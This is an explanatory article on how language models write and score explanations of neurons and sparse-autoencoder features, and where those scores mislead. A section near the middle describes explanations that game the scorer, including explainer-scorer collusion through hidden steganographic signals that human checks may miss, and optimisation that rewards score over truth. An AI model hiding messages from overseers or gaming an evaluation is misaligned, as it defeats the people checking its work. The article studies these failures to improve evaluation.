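# How trivial, adversarial and colluding explanations can game language-model explanation scorers

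## How language models write and score explanations of a network's parts

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to write and grade a description of every neuron in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Later groups have changed the parts they explain, the tests and the price, but the basic procedure is the same. One model (the explainer) writes an explanation, or label, for a part. Another (the scorer) uses the label to predict what the part does on some text, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

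Hardly anyone reads the labels one at a time, so the score often replaces human judgement. Whether that is justified depends on exactly what the test measures.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron in the network has an activation, a number that is at or near zero for most tokens. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large. Explaining a neuron, in the narrow sense, means finding what the tokens that make it fire have in common. The Decoder's report on OpenAI's work gives an example of a label from GPT-4: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

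Neurons turn out to be awkward things to label. Many are polysemantic, which means that one neuron fires in several contexts that have nothing to do with each other. A common hypothesis blames superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction across many neurons instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. It rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write it like this:

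$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the layer's list of activations at token $x$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires there (ReLU turns negative numbers into zero). The direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{\phi}(x)$. Training sets the weights $W$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$, and the directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained their SAEs to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the $f_i(x)$. The penalty pushes activations down, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. Fewer than 60 features were active at a time in the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain in *Automatically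 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

A neuron and an SAE direction each give one number per token. The methods below treat them alike, so "feature" here means either one.

A network can have hundreds of thousands of parts to explain. GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI explained, has 307,200 neurons. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and *DECODE* (2026) calls manual inspection infeasible at that scale. At one minute per feature, one person would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to label a single SAE at the top of that range.

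### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, divided the work between three models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the division: a small subject model (GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters) supplies the neurons, and a much larger explainer and a simulator, both GPT-4, do the labelling and the predicting. The simulator is the scorer in this design. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features and published their version with all its counts, which makes it the easier one to follow:

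1. Run the subject model over 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activation beside each token, and ask when the feature fires. The answer is the explanation.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 together with ten more fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five picked at random, and without the true activations. Ask for a predicted activation on every token.
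4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. That is the simulation score.

GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 in the simulating step because the procedure needs the model's log-probabilities (a measure of how likely it is to produce each possible next token), and OpenAI's public interface returned those only for GPT-3.5.

The correlation in the last step is Pearson's. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula as OpenAI's released code computes it, with all tokens of all passages in one pool:

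$$r=\frac{\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)(p_k-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2}}$$

The index $k$ runs over the tokens in the pool, $a_k$ is the true activation on token $k$, $p_k$ is the predicted activation, and a bar marks an average over the whole pool. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations.

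Suppose a feature fires only on the brand name in "The old Toyota stalled", so its activations on the four tokens are (0, 0, 10, 0). Given the label "old cars", a simulator predicts (0, 5, 10, 0), because "old" seems half relevant. The real activations average 2.5 and the predictions average 3.75. Subtracting each average from its own set of values, multiplying the results token by token and adding the products gives a numerator of 62.5. The sums of the squared differences are 75 and 68.75, so the correlation is 62.5 divided by the square root of their product, or 0.87.

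A label that is partly wrong about this feature still gets a high score, because the simulator put its largest number on the right token. If it had put 10 on "old" and 0 on "Toyota", the score would have been −0.33. Predictions of (0, 1, 2, 0) also score 0.87, because stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

Scores on real features are mostly lower. For the first five features of one of their SAEs, Cunningham and colleagues report scores that include 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references" and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 explanations of GPT-2 neurons scored at least 0.8, about one neuron in 300, and acknowledges that the vast majority scored poorly.

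The half-and-half mixture of passages in the third step is called top-and-random sampling, and it compensates for how rarely features fire. Ten fragments of 64 tokens make only 640 tokens. If all of them were chosen at random, they would probably contain no strong activations for any but the most common features, so the simulator would have none to predict. Cunningham and colleagues say that random text would be preferable with a large enough sample, and treat the mixture as a way to manage with a small one. The mixture is biased towards the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, which favours certain kinds of label.

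### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is hard for the scorer, which must give a number for every token in a format that few models have seen in training. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that if a feature is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere, predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. An explanation should therefore work as a classifier that separates passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not.

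In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a whole passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* (EleutherAI, 2024) used 50 passages that activated the feature and 20 random passages that did not. The 50 were drawn equally from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strength, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The scorer received the passages five at a time in random order.

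Fuzzing tests explanations on individual tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in a passage with double angle brackets, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For a feature that fires on idioms, a correct item would have the brackets around "over the moon" in a sentence about a man delighted to find something, and an incorrect item would have them around other words. The 2024 test had 70 items per feature, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with wrong tokens marked, in the same typical number. Later versions of the software also mark tokens in passages where the feature never fires, and the placement of those marks affects whether a rule can pass the test without the explanation.

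Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A label that names the right word but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, particularly when the word is common. A label that identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong token within it can still score well on detection. Paulo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, therefore advise using both tests.

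With 50 positives and 20 negatives, plain accuracy would mislead. A scorer that answered yes to everything would be right on 50 of 70 items, or 71%. Balanced accuracy repairs this by averaging the two success rates:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positives answered yes} + \text{share of negatives answered no}\big)$$

The scorer that always agrees now gets the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, the same as blind guessing. One that accepts 45 of the 50 positives and rejects 12 of the 20 negatives gets the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75. Some papers, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer rates a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gets 0.5 on this measure too. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 therefore means something very different from a simulation score of 0.75, because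 guessing gets 0.5 on the first scale and about 0 on the second.

The yes-or-no tests are cheap mainly because the scorer has so little to write and needs fewer worked examples in its prompt. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it takes to score features on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, as the scorer:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Dollars per 100,000 features |
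|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 |

One-pass simulation needs log-probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of the strongest closed models do not give out. With those models, simulation has to go token by token, which costs roughly 30 times as much as detection. EleutherAI estimated that labeling and scoring all 1.5 million features of a set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Small projects cost little. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a run over 540 features that cost about $50, of which $45 went to scoring.

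Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, yet they seem to match human opinion about as well or better. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. That is decent agreement, but the raters were doing roughly the same task as the scorer, and they had no more access than the scorer to what the network does with the feature.

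### Where the scores are used

Most people who see these labels find them on Neuronpedia, a public website where visitors can look up a feature and see its label, the passages that activate it and, for some features, stored scoring runs. The labels come from several explainers. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page covers labels made with OpenAI's method, including one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for a feature of Google's Gemma 2B: "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses".

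Researchers also average the scores over many features to grade a whole SAE or a method of finding features. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each of several methods and found that SAE features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the lead shrank in later layers. That result was much of their evidence that SAEs find more interpretable units. Paulo and colleagues report that SAEs score well above neurons, and that SAEs with more features score higher. The SAEBench benchmark includes a detection score among its eight measures of SAE quality.

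Researchers can use the same averages to compare groups of features inside one SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the 100 features whose removal most damages the model's output with 100 random ones. Two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write labels for the features and test the other's labels.

Researchers can also use scores as targets for optimization, usually by changing the explanation. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Paulo and colleagues list training explainers as one reason to want a score that takes little compute. Bills and colleagues instead changed what was being explained. They had GPT-4 explain a direction in GPT-2's activations, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched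 the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the two steps. In the layer they used for comparison, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

### What a score may be taken to support

A simulation score of 0.8 describes how well predictions made from an explanation match the actual activations of a part of the network. Readers take it as support for claims that vary widely in strength, but the usual tests directly address only the weakest of them.

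Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only whether a label predicts a feature's activations on the passages used. OpenAI warned from the start that a high-scoring explanation could do very badly on unfamiliar text, since it describes a correlation and not the mechanism. Zhang and Wang add that the evidence depends on the choice of passages, explainer and evaluator, and that a label should beat an uninformative baseline. A label can also predict a feature's activations without singling that feature out. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "plural nouns" with a score of 0.95. The label predicts when this feature fires, but it may predict many other features equally well, and the test does not compare features with one another.

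It is a bigger step to claim that the label describes something the network learned. Text has plenty of regularity before any network trains on it. Imagine a unit that adds up its inputs with random weights. Some tokens will happen to give large sums, and a label that names those tokens will predict the unit's activations, even though training put nothing there. Good predictions alone cannot rule this out, so the claim needs a comparison with a network or a feature that learned nothing. Paulo and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for one of their newer scores. They set the features of a trained SAE beside those of a randomly initialised one, and beside real features with labels assigned at random, and the trained features with their own labels came out clearly different. (The language model underneath was a trained one throughout, so the control concerns what the SAE learned.)

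For steering a model or predicting what it will do, the most important claim is that the label describes the feature's effect on the output. But a label can predict when a feature activates without describing that effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. "Full stops" predicts its activations perfectly in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) formally separates two readings of an explanation. The observational reading is that the neuron fires on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. The interventional reading is that the neuron is a causal link through which the concept affects what the model does.

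Some features have a simple effect on the model's output but are hard to describe by the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small open model, that fires on various function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but makes "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues call these output features, and found that features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects.

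Tests of this causal claim exist, but they cost more. Bills and colleagues defined an ablation score, in which they overwrite the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token predictions on text $x$, and AvgJSD is a distance between two sets of predictions, averaged over the tokens. The numerator measures how far the predictions move when the simulated values $s(x)$ replace the neuron's own, and the denominator measures how far they move when the neuron is fixed at its average $\mu$. A label scores 1 if its simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Bills and colleagues mostly reported the plain correlation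 instead, which they found to be a reasonable substitute that needs much less computation.

Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring, which does not use the feature's activations. The subject model writes text with and without an artificial change to the feature, and the score is how much more probability the scorer assigns to the label after reading the changed text than after reading the unchanged text. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes a model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe.

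### Trivial, adversarial and colluding explanations

An explanation games the scorer when it gets a high score for some reason other than being true and informative. This can happen in three ways.

A trivial explanation scores well while saying very little about the feature. For example, a feature that fires on the full stops in legal citations might be labelled "punctuation". In a fuzzing test, the wrongly marked tokens will mostly be words, so the scorer can pick out the correct items from this label without knowing that the feature is specific to legal citations. The label is true but omits nearly everything a reader would want to know.

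An adversarial explanation comes from searching for a high score, whether or not the explanation is true. The search can be as elaborate as training an explainer with the score as its reward, or as simple as writing ten labels and keeping the one that scores highest. EleutherAI's ideas for future work include an explainer that raises its score step by step, given its earlier attempts and their scores. This is a legitimate method, and it produces more accurate labels as long as more accurate labels score higher. When they don't, the same search will select whatever raises the score, and the error won't be visible in the score itself.

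A colluding explanation means one thing to a human reader but carries extra information to the scorer, through something that only the explainer and the scorer share. Bills and colleagues worried about this as a form of steganography, the hiding of a message inside an innocent text. They checked whether people also preferred the explanations that scored well, and found that they did. This check would catch high-scoring labels that read like gibberish, but it would be less effective against a sensible label that also carries a hidden signal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, as explainer and scorer. This reduces what the two share, although models trained on much the same internet text will still have a good deal in common.

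Adversarial and colluding explanations require either optimisation or intent. Two models may share an odd association by accident, for instance, but it becomes a working code only through selection by the score or deliberate use. Trivial explanations can arise without either, because an untuned explainer following its prompt as well as it can will produce them whenever a vague label is enough to pass the test.

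## Labels that are too general or too narrow

Whether a vague label gets a high score depends on the passages in the test and on the metric, the formula that turns the scorer's predictions into a number. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 metrics give lower scores to labels that are clearly too general and to labels that are clearly too narrow. Only five reliably did both. Neither balanced accuracy, a common metric for detection and fuzzing, nor correlation on a top-and-random sample was among the five.

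### A neuron for pets

The opening example uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires only on the first three. The label "dog" applies to two of the pictures, and "animal" applies to all six.

Three counts describe how well a label matches the neuron. True positives (TP) are pictures where the label applies and the neuron fires. False positives (FP) are pictures where the label applies but the neuron is silent. False negatives (FN) are pictures where the neuron fires but the label doesn't apply. Four metrics follow from them:

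$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers. Precision is the share of the cases the label covers in which the neuron fires. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cases where the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

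| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall alone can't separate "animal" from "pet", and precision alone can't separate "dog" or "cat" from "pet". IoU and F1 both put "pet" on top. These two always rank labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). (Some papers treat the label as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall". Here the neuron is always the truth.)

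Many published studies rely on recall alone. In the usual human study of image neurons, raters look at the pictures that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. They never see the bear or the monkey, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score.

EleutherAI gives a text example of the same problem, in which a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but misses every "stop" after "won't".

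An explainer can easily write a label that is too general or too narrow. If it is shown the word "stop" only in passages where the feature fires, it has no evidence that the preceding word matters, so its label may be too general. If it is shown only the strongest activations, it may describe those and miss the rest. EleutherAI found that labels written from top passages alone were too narrow. A label for a polysemantic neuron can also be too narrow, because it may name only one of the neuron's meanings.

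### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that need no knowledge of what the labels mean. They start with a neuron $k$ and the list $c_k$ of inputs to which its correct label applies. The Missing Labels test removes each input from the list with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random wrong inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too general. In both tests the score $s$ ought to fall. The result for a metric is the share of neurons on which it does:

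$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbb{1}\big[\,s(a_k,c'_k)-s(a_k,c_k)<-0.001\,\big]$$

Here $K$ is the set of neurons, $a_k$ is the activations of neuron $k$, $c'_k$ is the damaged list, and the bracket equals 1 if the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001, no matter how much more.

They ran both tests on real units in eight settings. Six were image models, including classifiers of objects, places and birds, and two were versions of GPT-2. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept exactly, with firing rates from about half of all inputs down to one in 10,000. To pass, a metric had to fall on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, averaged over the eight settings, and again when averaged over the simulated neurons. The averages for the real units were as follows:

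| Metric | Missing Labels (%) | Extra Labels (%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99 | 0 | fails on general labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 | fails on general labels |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | 95 | 59 | fails on general labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88 | 60 | fails on general labels |
| Precision | 46 | 100 | fails on narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | 60 | 99 | fails on narrow labels |
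| Accuracy | 24 | 70 | fails on both |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64 | 49 | fails on both |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99 | 100 | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 | passes |
| AUPRC | 96 | 99 | passes |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | passes |
| IoU | 94 | 100 | passes |

Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation where the label applies, minus its average where the label doesn't. Dropping half of the correct inputs from the label barely changes the first average, so a label that is too narrow scores almost as well as the correct one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without subtracting the averages first.

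Some results differed from the averages. In the Missing Labels test, F1 fell for only 57% of a place classifier's output neurons, and AUPRC fell for 84%. Of the five metrics that passed, only correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% in all eight settings.

A second experiment shows the damage more directly. It used the output neurons of an image classifier, whose meanings are known because each neuron stands for a class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They first used 1,000 ordinary classes, then added 400 broader categories both as neurons and as candidate labels.

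| Metric | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |

Every metric in this table looks excellent when the only candidates are the ordinary classes, because a wrong label is then almost entirely wrong. The metrics start to differ when the candidates also include more general versions of the right label. A researcher who tests a metric only against randomly chosen wrong labels could therefore miss its weakness on overly general ones.

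### Why rare features hide the error

Balanced accuracy would have shown that the label "animal" is too general for the six pictures. The label gets all the positives right and all three negatives wrong, so its score is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. Balanced accuracy works less well when the feature is rare.

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and a label covers all 100 of them plus 100 others where the feature is silent. Half of what the label predicts is false. Recall is 1. Of the 9,900 passages where the feature is silent, the label correctly excludes 9,800, or 99.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, 0.995. Precision is 0.5, F1 is 200/300, or 0.67, and the correlation is

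$$\frac{100\cdot 9800-100\cdot 0}{\sqrt{200\cdot 100\cdot 9900\cdot 9800}}\approx 0.70$$

The same false positives lower F1 by a third but balanced accuracy by only half a percentage point. When a feature is rare, balanced accuracy divides the false positives by the very large number of passages where the feature is inactive, while F1 and precision compare them with the small number of true positives.

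This holds in general. Let $\gamma$ be the share of inputs on which the feature fires. A label that covers all of them and an equal number of wrong ones loses

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

in balanced accuracy, compared with a perfect label. The loss is 0.056 for a feature that fires on a tenth of inputs, 0.005 for one that fires on a hundredth, and 0.0005 for one that fires on a thousandth. F1 loses a third at every rate.

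The results on real units fit this explanation. Balanced accuracy passed the Extra Labels test on all units for the bird dataset, where every concept applies to at least 5% of the pictures. It passed on fewer than 10% of the output neurons of the two GPT-2 models. SAE features are designed to fire rarely. If 60 features out of 16,384 are active at a time, the average feature fires on 0.37% of tokens, which is well within the range where the loss becomes hard to notice.

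### Why top-and-random sampling makes it worse

Plain correlation passes both tests easily, but OpenAI's simulation score loses this advantage because it is calculated on a mix of top-activating and random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this sampling with 25 inputs from the most activating 0.2% and 25 random ones, the correlation fell for only 60% of real units in the Extra Labels test. On the ideal neurons, the pass rate depended almost entirely on how rare the concept was. It was 93% for a concept present in a tenth of inputs, 23% for one present in a hundredth, and 3% for one present in a thousandth.

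With half of the sample taken from the strongest activations, the score mostly measures whether the label covers those, which is close to recall. The random half is supposed to catch false positives, but it rarely contains any. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* works through a case in which a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of the years it names. If a share $p$ of passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of OpenAI's five random passages does is

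$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

For a string that occurs in one passage in a thousand, this is half a percent. The other 99.5% of the time, the mistake can't affect the score at all. OpenAI's test isn't quite as blind as the imitation with 50 separate inputs, because every passage brings dozens of other tokens that the simulator must also get right. That helps if the passage happens to contain the misleading word in a second place, but usually it won't. (The order of the passages in OpenAI's files can also serve as a cue, which is a separate problem.)

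Detection with random negatives has the same gap. Suppose we test the over-general label from the earlier example, where the feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, on 50 active passages and 20 random silent ones. About 82% of the time, none of the 20 will be among the 100 that the label wrongly covers. The label then gets a perfect score on both balanced accuracy and F1, because the sample contains no false positives. If all 20 negatives came from those 100 passages instead, balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5 and F1 only to 0.83. The choice of negatives therefore matters at least as much as the choice of metric, so advice to use F1 should also specify which passages to compute it on.

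### An audit of GPT-4's most confident labels

Two years before the label tests, Huang and colleagues had checked how accurate high-scoring labels really were. They sampled 300 of about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations scored at least 0.8. (OpenAI's own announcement counts just over 1,000 such neurons.) For each one they built two sets of sentences:

1. To find false positives, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and had it write a sentence around each. If the explanation is right, the neuron should fire on all of them.
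2. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron fires, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, they all should.

They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. GPT-3.5 was weakest on explanations about spelling, so they tested those with pattern-matching code.

The GPT-4 explanations tested were the best-scoring out of about 300,000. Their average precision was 0.64, meaning the neurons failed to fire on about a third of what their labels covered. Average recall was 0.50, so about half of what the neurons fired on fell outside the labels. The labels did contain real information, since their average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

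The label "days of the week" for one of their example neurons is both too general and too narrow. The neuron fires on weekdays only when they follow "on", and it also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Other neurons also fired on the opposite of their label. One labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to big or major ones. Of 100 explanations with false negatives that the team inspected, at least six involved antonyms, but in most cases the extra activations had no clear relation to the label.

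Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score, so a reader can't pick out the accurate labels among them by taking the highest scores. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with, so the result doesn't show whether a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2.

The recall figure is probably unfairly low. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A label that describes the strong activations well would lose recall for every weak one it misses. This objection doesn't help much with precision, because counting even slight activations as successes favours the label.

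Ambiguous wording also causes some of the error. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. The precision of "pizza and related food items" depends on how broadly a reader interprets "related", and more than 30% of all the GPT-2 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, are less ambiguous and had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

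### Testing whether the labels describe causes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons do what their labels suggest. Their method, an interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. To test a neuron labeled "years", they would run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation, then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the model relies on the neuron for the year in this task, it should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

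Intervening on a single neuron rarely changes the model's answer, so the researchers intervened on groups of neurons. They picked common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover 80,000 of the explanations. They then gave the model tasks that depend on those concepts, such as converting miles or naming a capital. For each task, they used 256 pairs of sentences and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They chose the neurons either at random, by the GPT-4 score of explanations that mention the concept, or by how closely a neuron's activations followed the relevant words in the test sentences.

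On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

Selecting neurons by their activations worked better than selecting them by their explanations, so the explanations' failure can't be blamed entirely on the tasks or on neurons being the wrong unit to study. The activation method did have an advantage, since it used the test sentences themselves. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour, so part of the failure does come from using neurons as the unit, and SAE features might do better.

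### What the label tests leave out

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests, but its ability to pick out the correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons. All the other metrics stayed the same. Adding a constant like this makes no functional difference, because the next layer can absorb it, so they recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

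The tests also use the true labels from a dataset, which is equivalent to having a scorer that never makes a mistake. They can show that a metric is bad even under ideal conditions, but they can't detect a scorer that misreads the label or gets its answers from somewhere other than the label. The evidence from language models covers only the output neurons for the 500 most common tokens in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, and no SAE features. The argument from rarity is the stronger reason to expect the same problem in SAEs, because it doesn't depend on the kind of model.

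Random extra inputs only approximate a real generalisation such as "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues checked this with WordNet, a database of word meanings, by replacing each image class with the next broader category. They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics do pass, but the numbers changed quite a lot. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons with real categories and for none with random inputs. The random version may therefore exaggerate how often balanced accuracy misses an over-general label.

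The tests cover only input-based explanations, which describe what makes a unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues consider explanations of a unit's effect on the output equally important, but leave them to other methods.

### Better samples and deliberate counterexamples

Computing correlation over all inputs is expensive if people supply the judgements. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the cost at about $600 for one neuron and one label, with three raters for each picture. Their remedy is importance sampling. They show raters more of the pictures where the neuron fires and a cheap image model finds the concept, then give each judgement a weight that cancels the over-representation:

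$$r_{\text{est}}=\frac{w_1A_1C_1+w_2A_2C_2+\dots+w_nA_nC_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures in the sample, and $A$ and $C$ are a picture's standardised activation and judgement. Its weight $w$ is the chance of drawing it under uniform sampling divided by the chance under the sampling they used. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong activations but does not correct for this. The new method needed about 30 times fewer judgements than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. Rater mistakes were the other obstacle. At the 13% error rate they measured, false positives from careless raters can outnumber the real cases of a rare concept, so they combined several ratings with Bayes' rule, which cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. All this work was on image models.

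*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds theory that the label tests lacked. It bounds how much a label's measured match can differ from its match on new data. It also gives a procedure that returns a set of candidate concepts with a statistical guarantee, instead of only the single best concept.

For SAE features, the more common remedy is to look for harder negatives. EleutherAI proposed taking them from passages that activate a neighbouring feature (one with a similar direction). A neighbour of the "stop" feature might fire on "stop" in other contexts, which the vague label wrongly covers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* runs this kind of test alongside the ordinary one, with up to 50 such passages per feature.

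Existing text may not contain a counterexample to a label that is too general. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the label "Tom" has perfect precision and recall there, and no metric or choice of passages from that data can expose the error. The paper also reports an informal check in which language models turned labels into search patterns, and the matches were then compared with the features' activations. About half of the tested features had near-perfect labels, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. Search patterns suit labels that name particular strings, so these proportions could well differ for more abstract features.

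The alternative is to write new text and run the model on it. *SAGE* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes labels and tests them on sentences it writes, examined a feature with a broad label on Neuronpedia. The feature responded only to the ending of "can't", and didn't fire on "won't" or "don't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the feature, but text about the programming language Dart did.

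Such tests are good at exposing labels that are too general, but they have the opposite bias, toward labels that are too narrow. Text written from the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate EleutherAI's feature every time, and the result would not show that the label omits "won't". Huang and colleagues avoided this by measuring precision on text written from the label and recall on text from a corpus, which is still a sensible approach.

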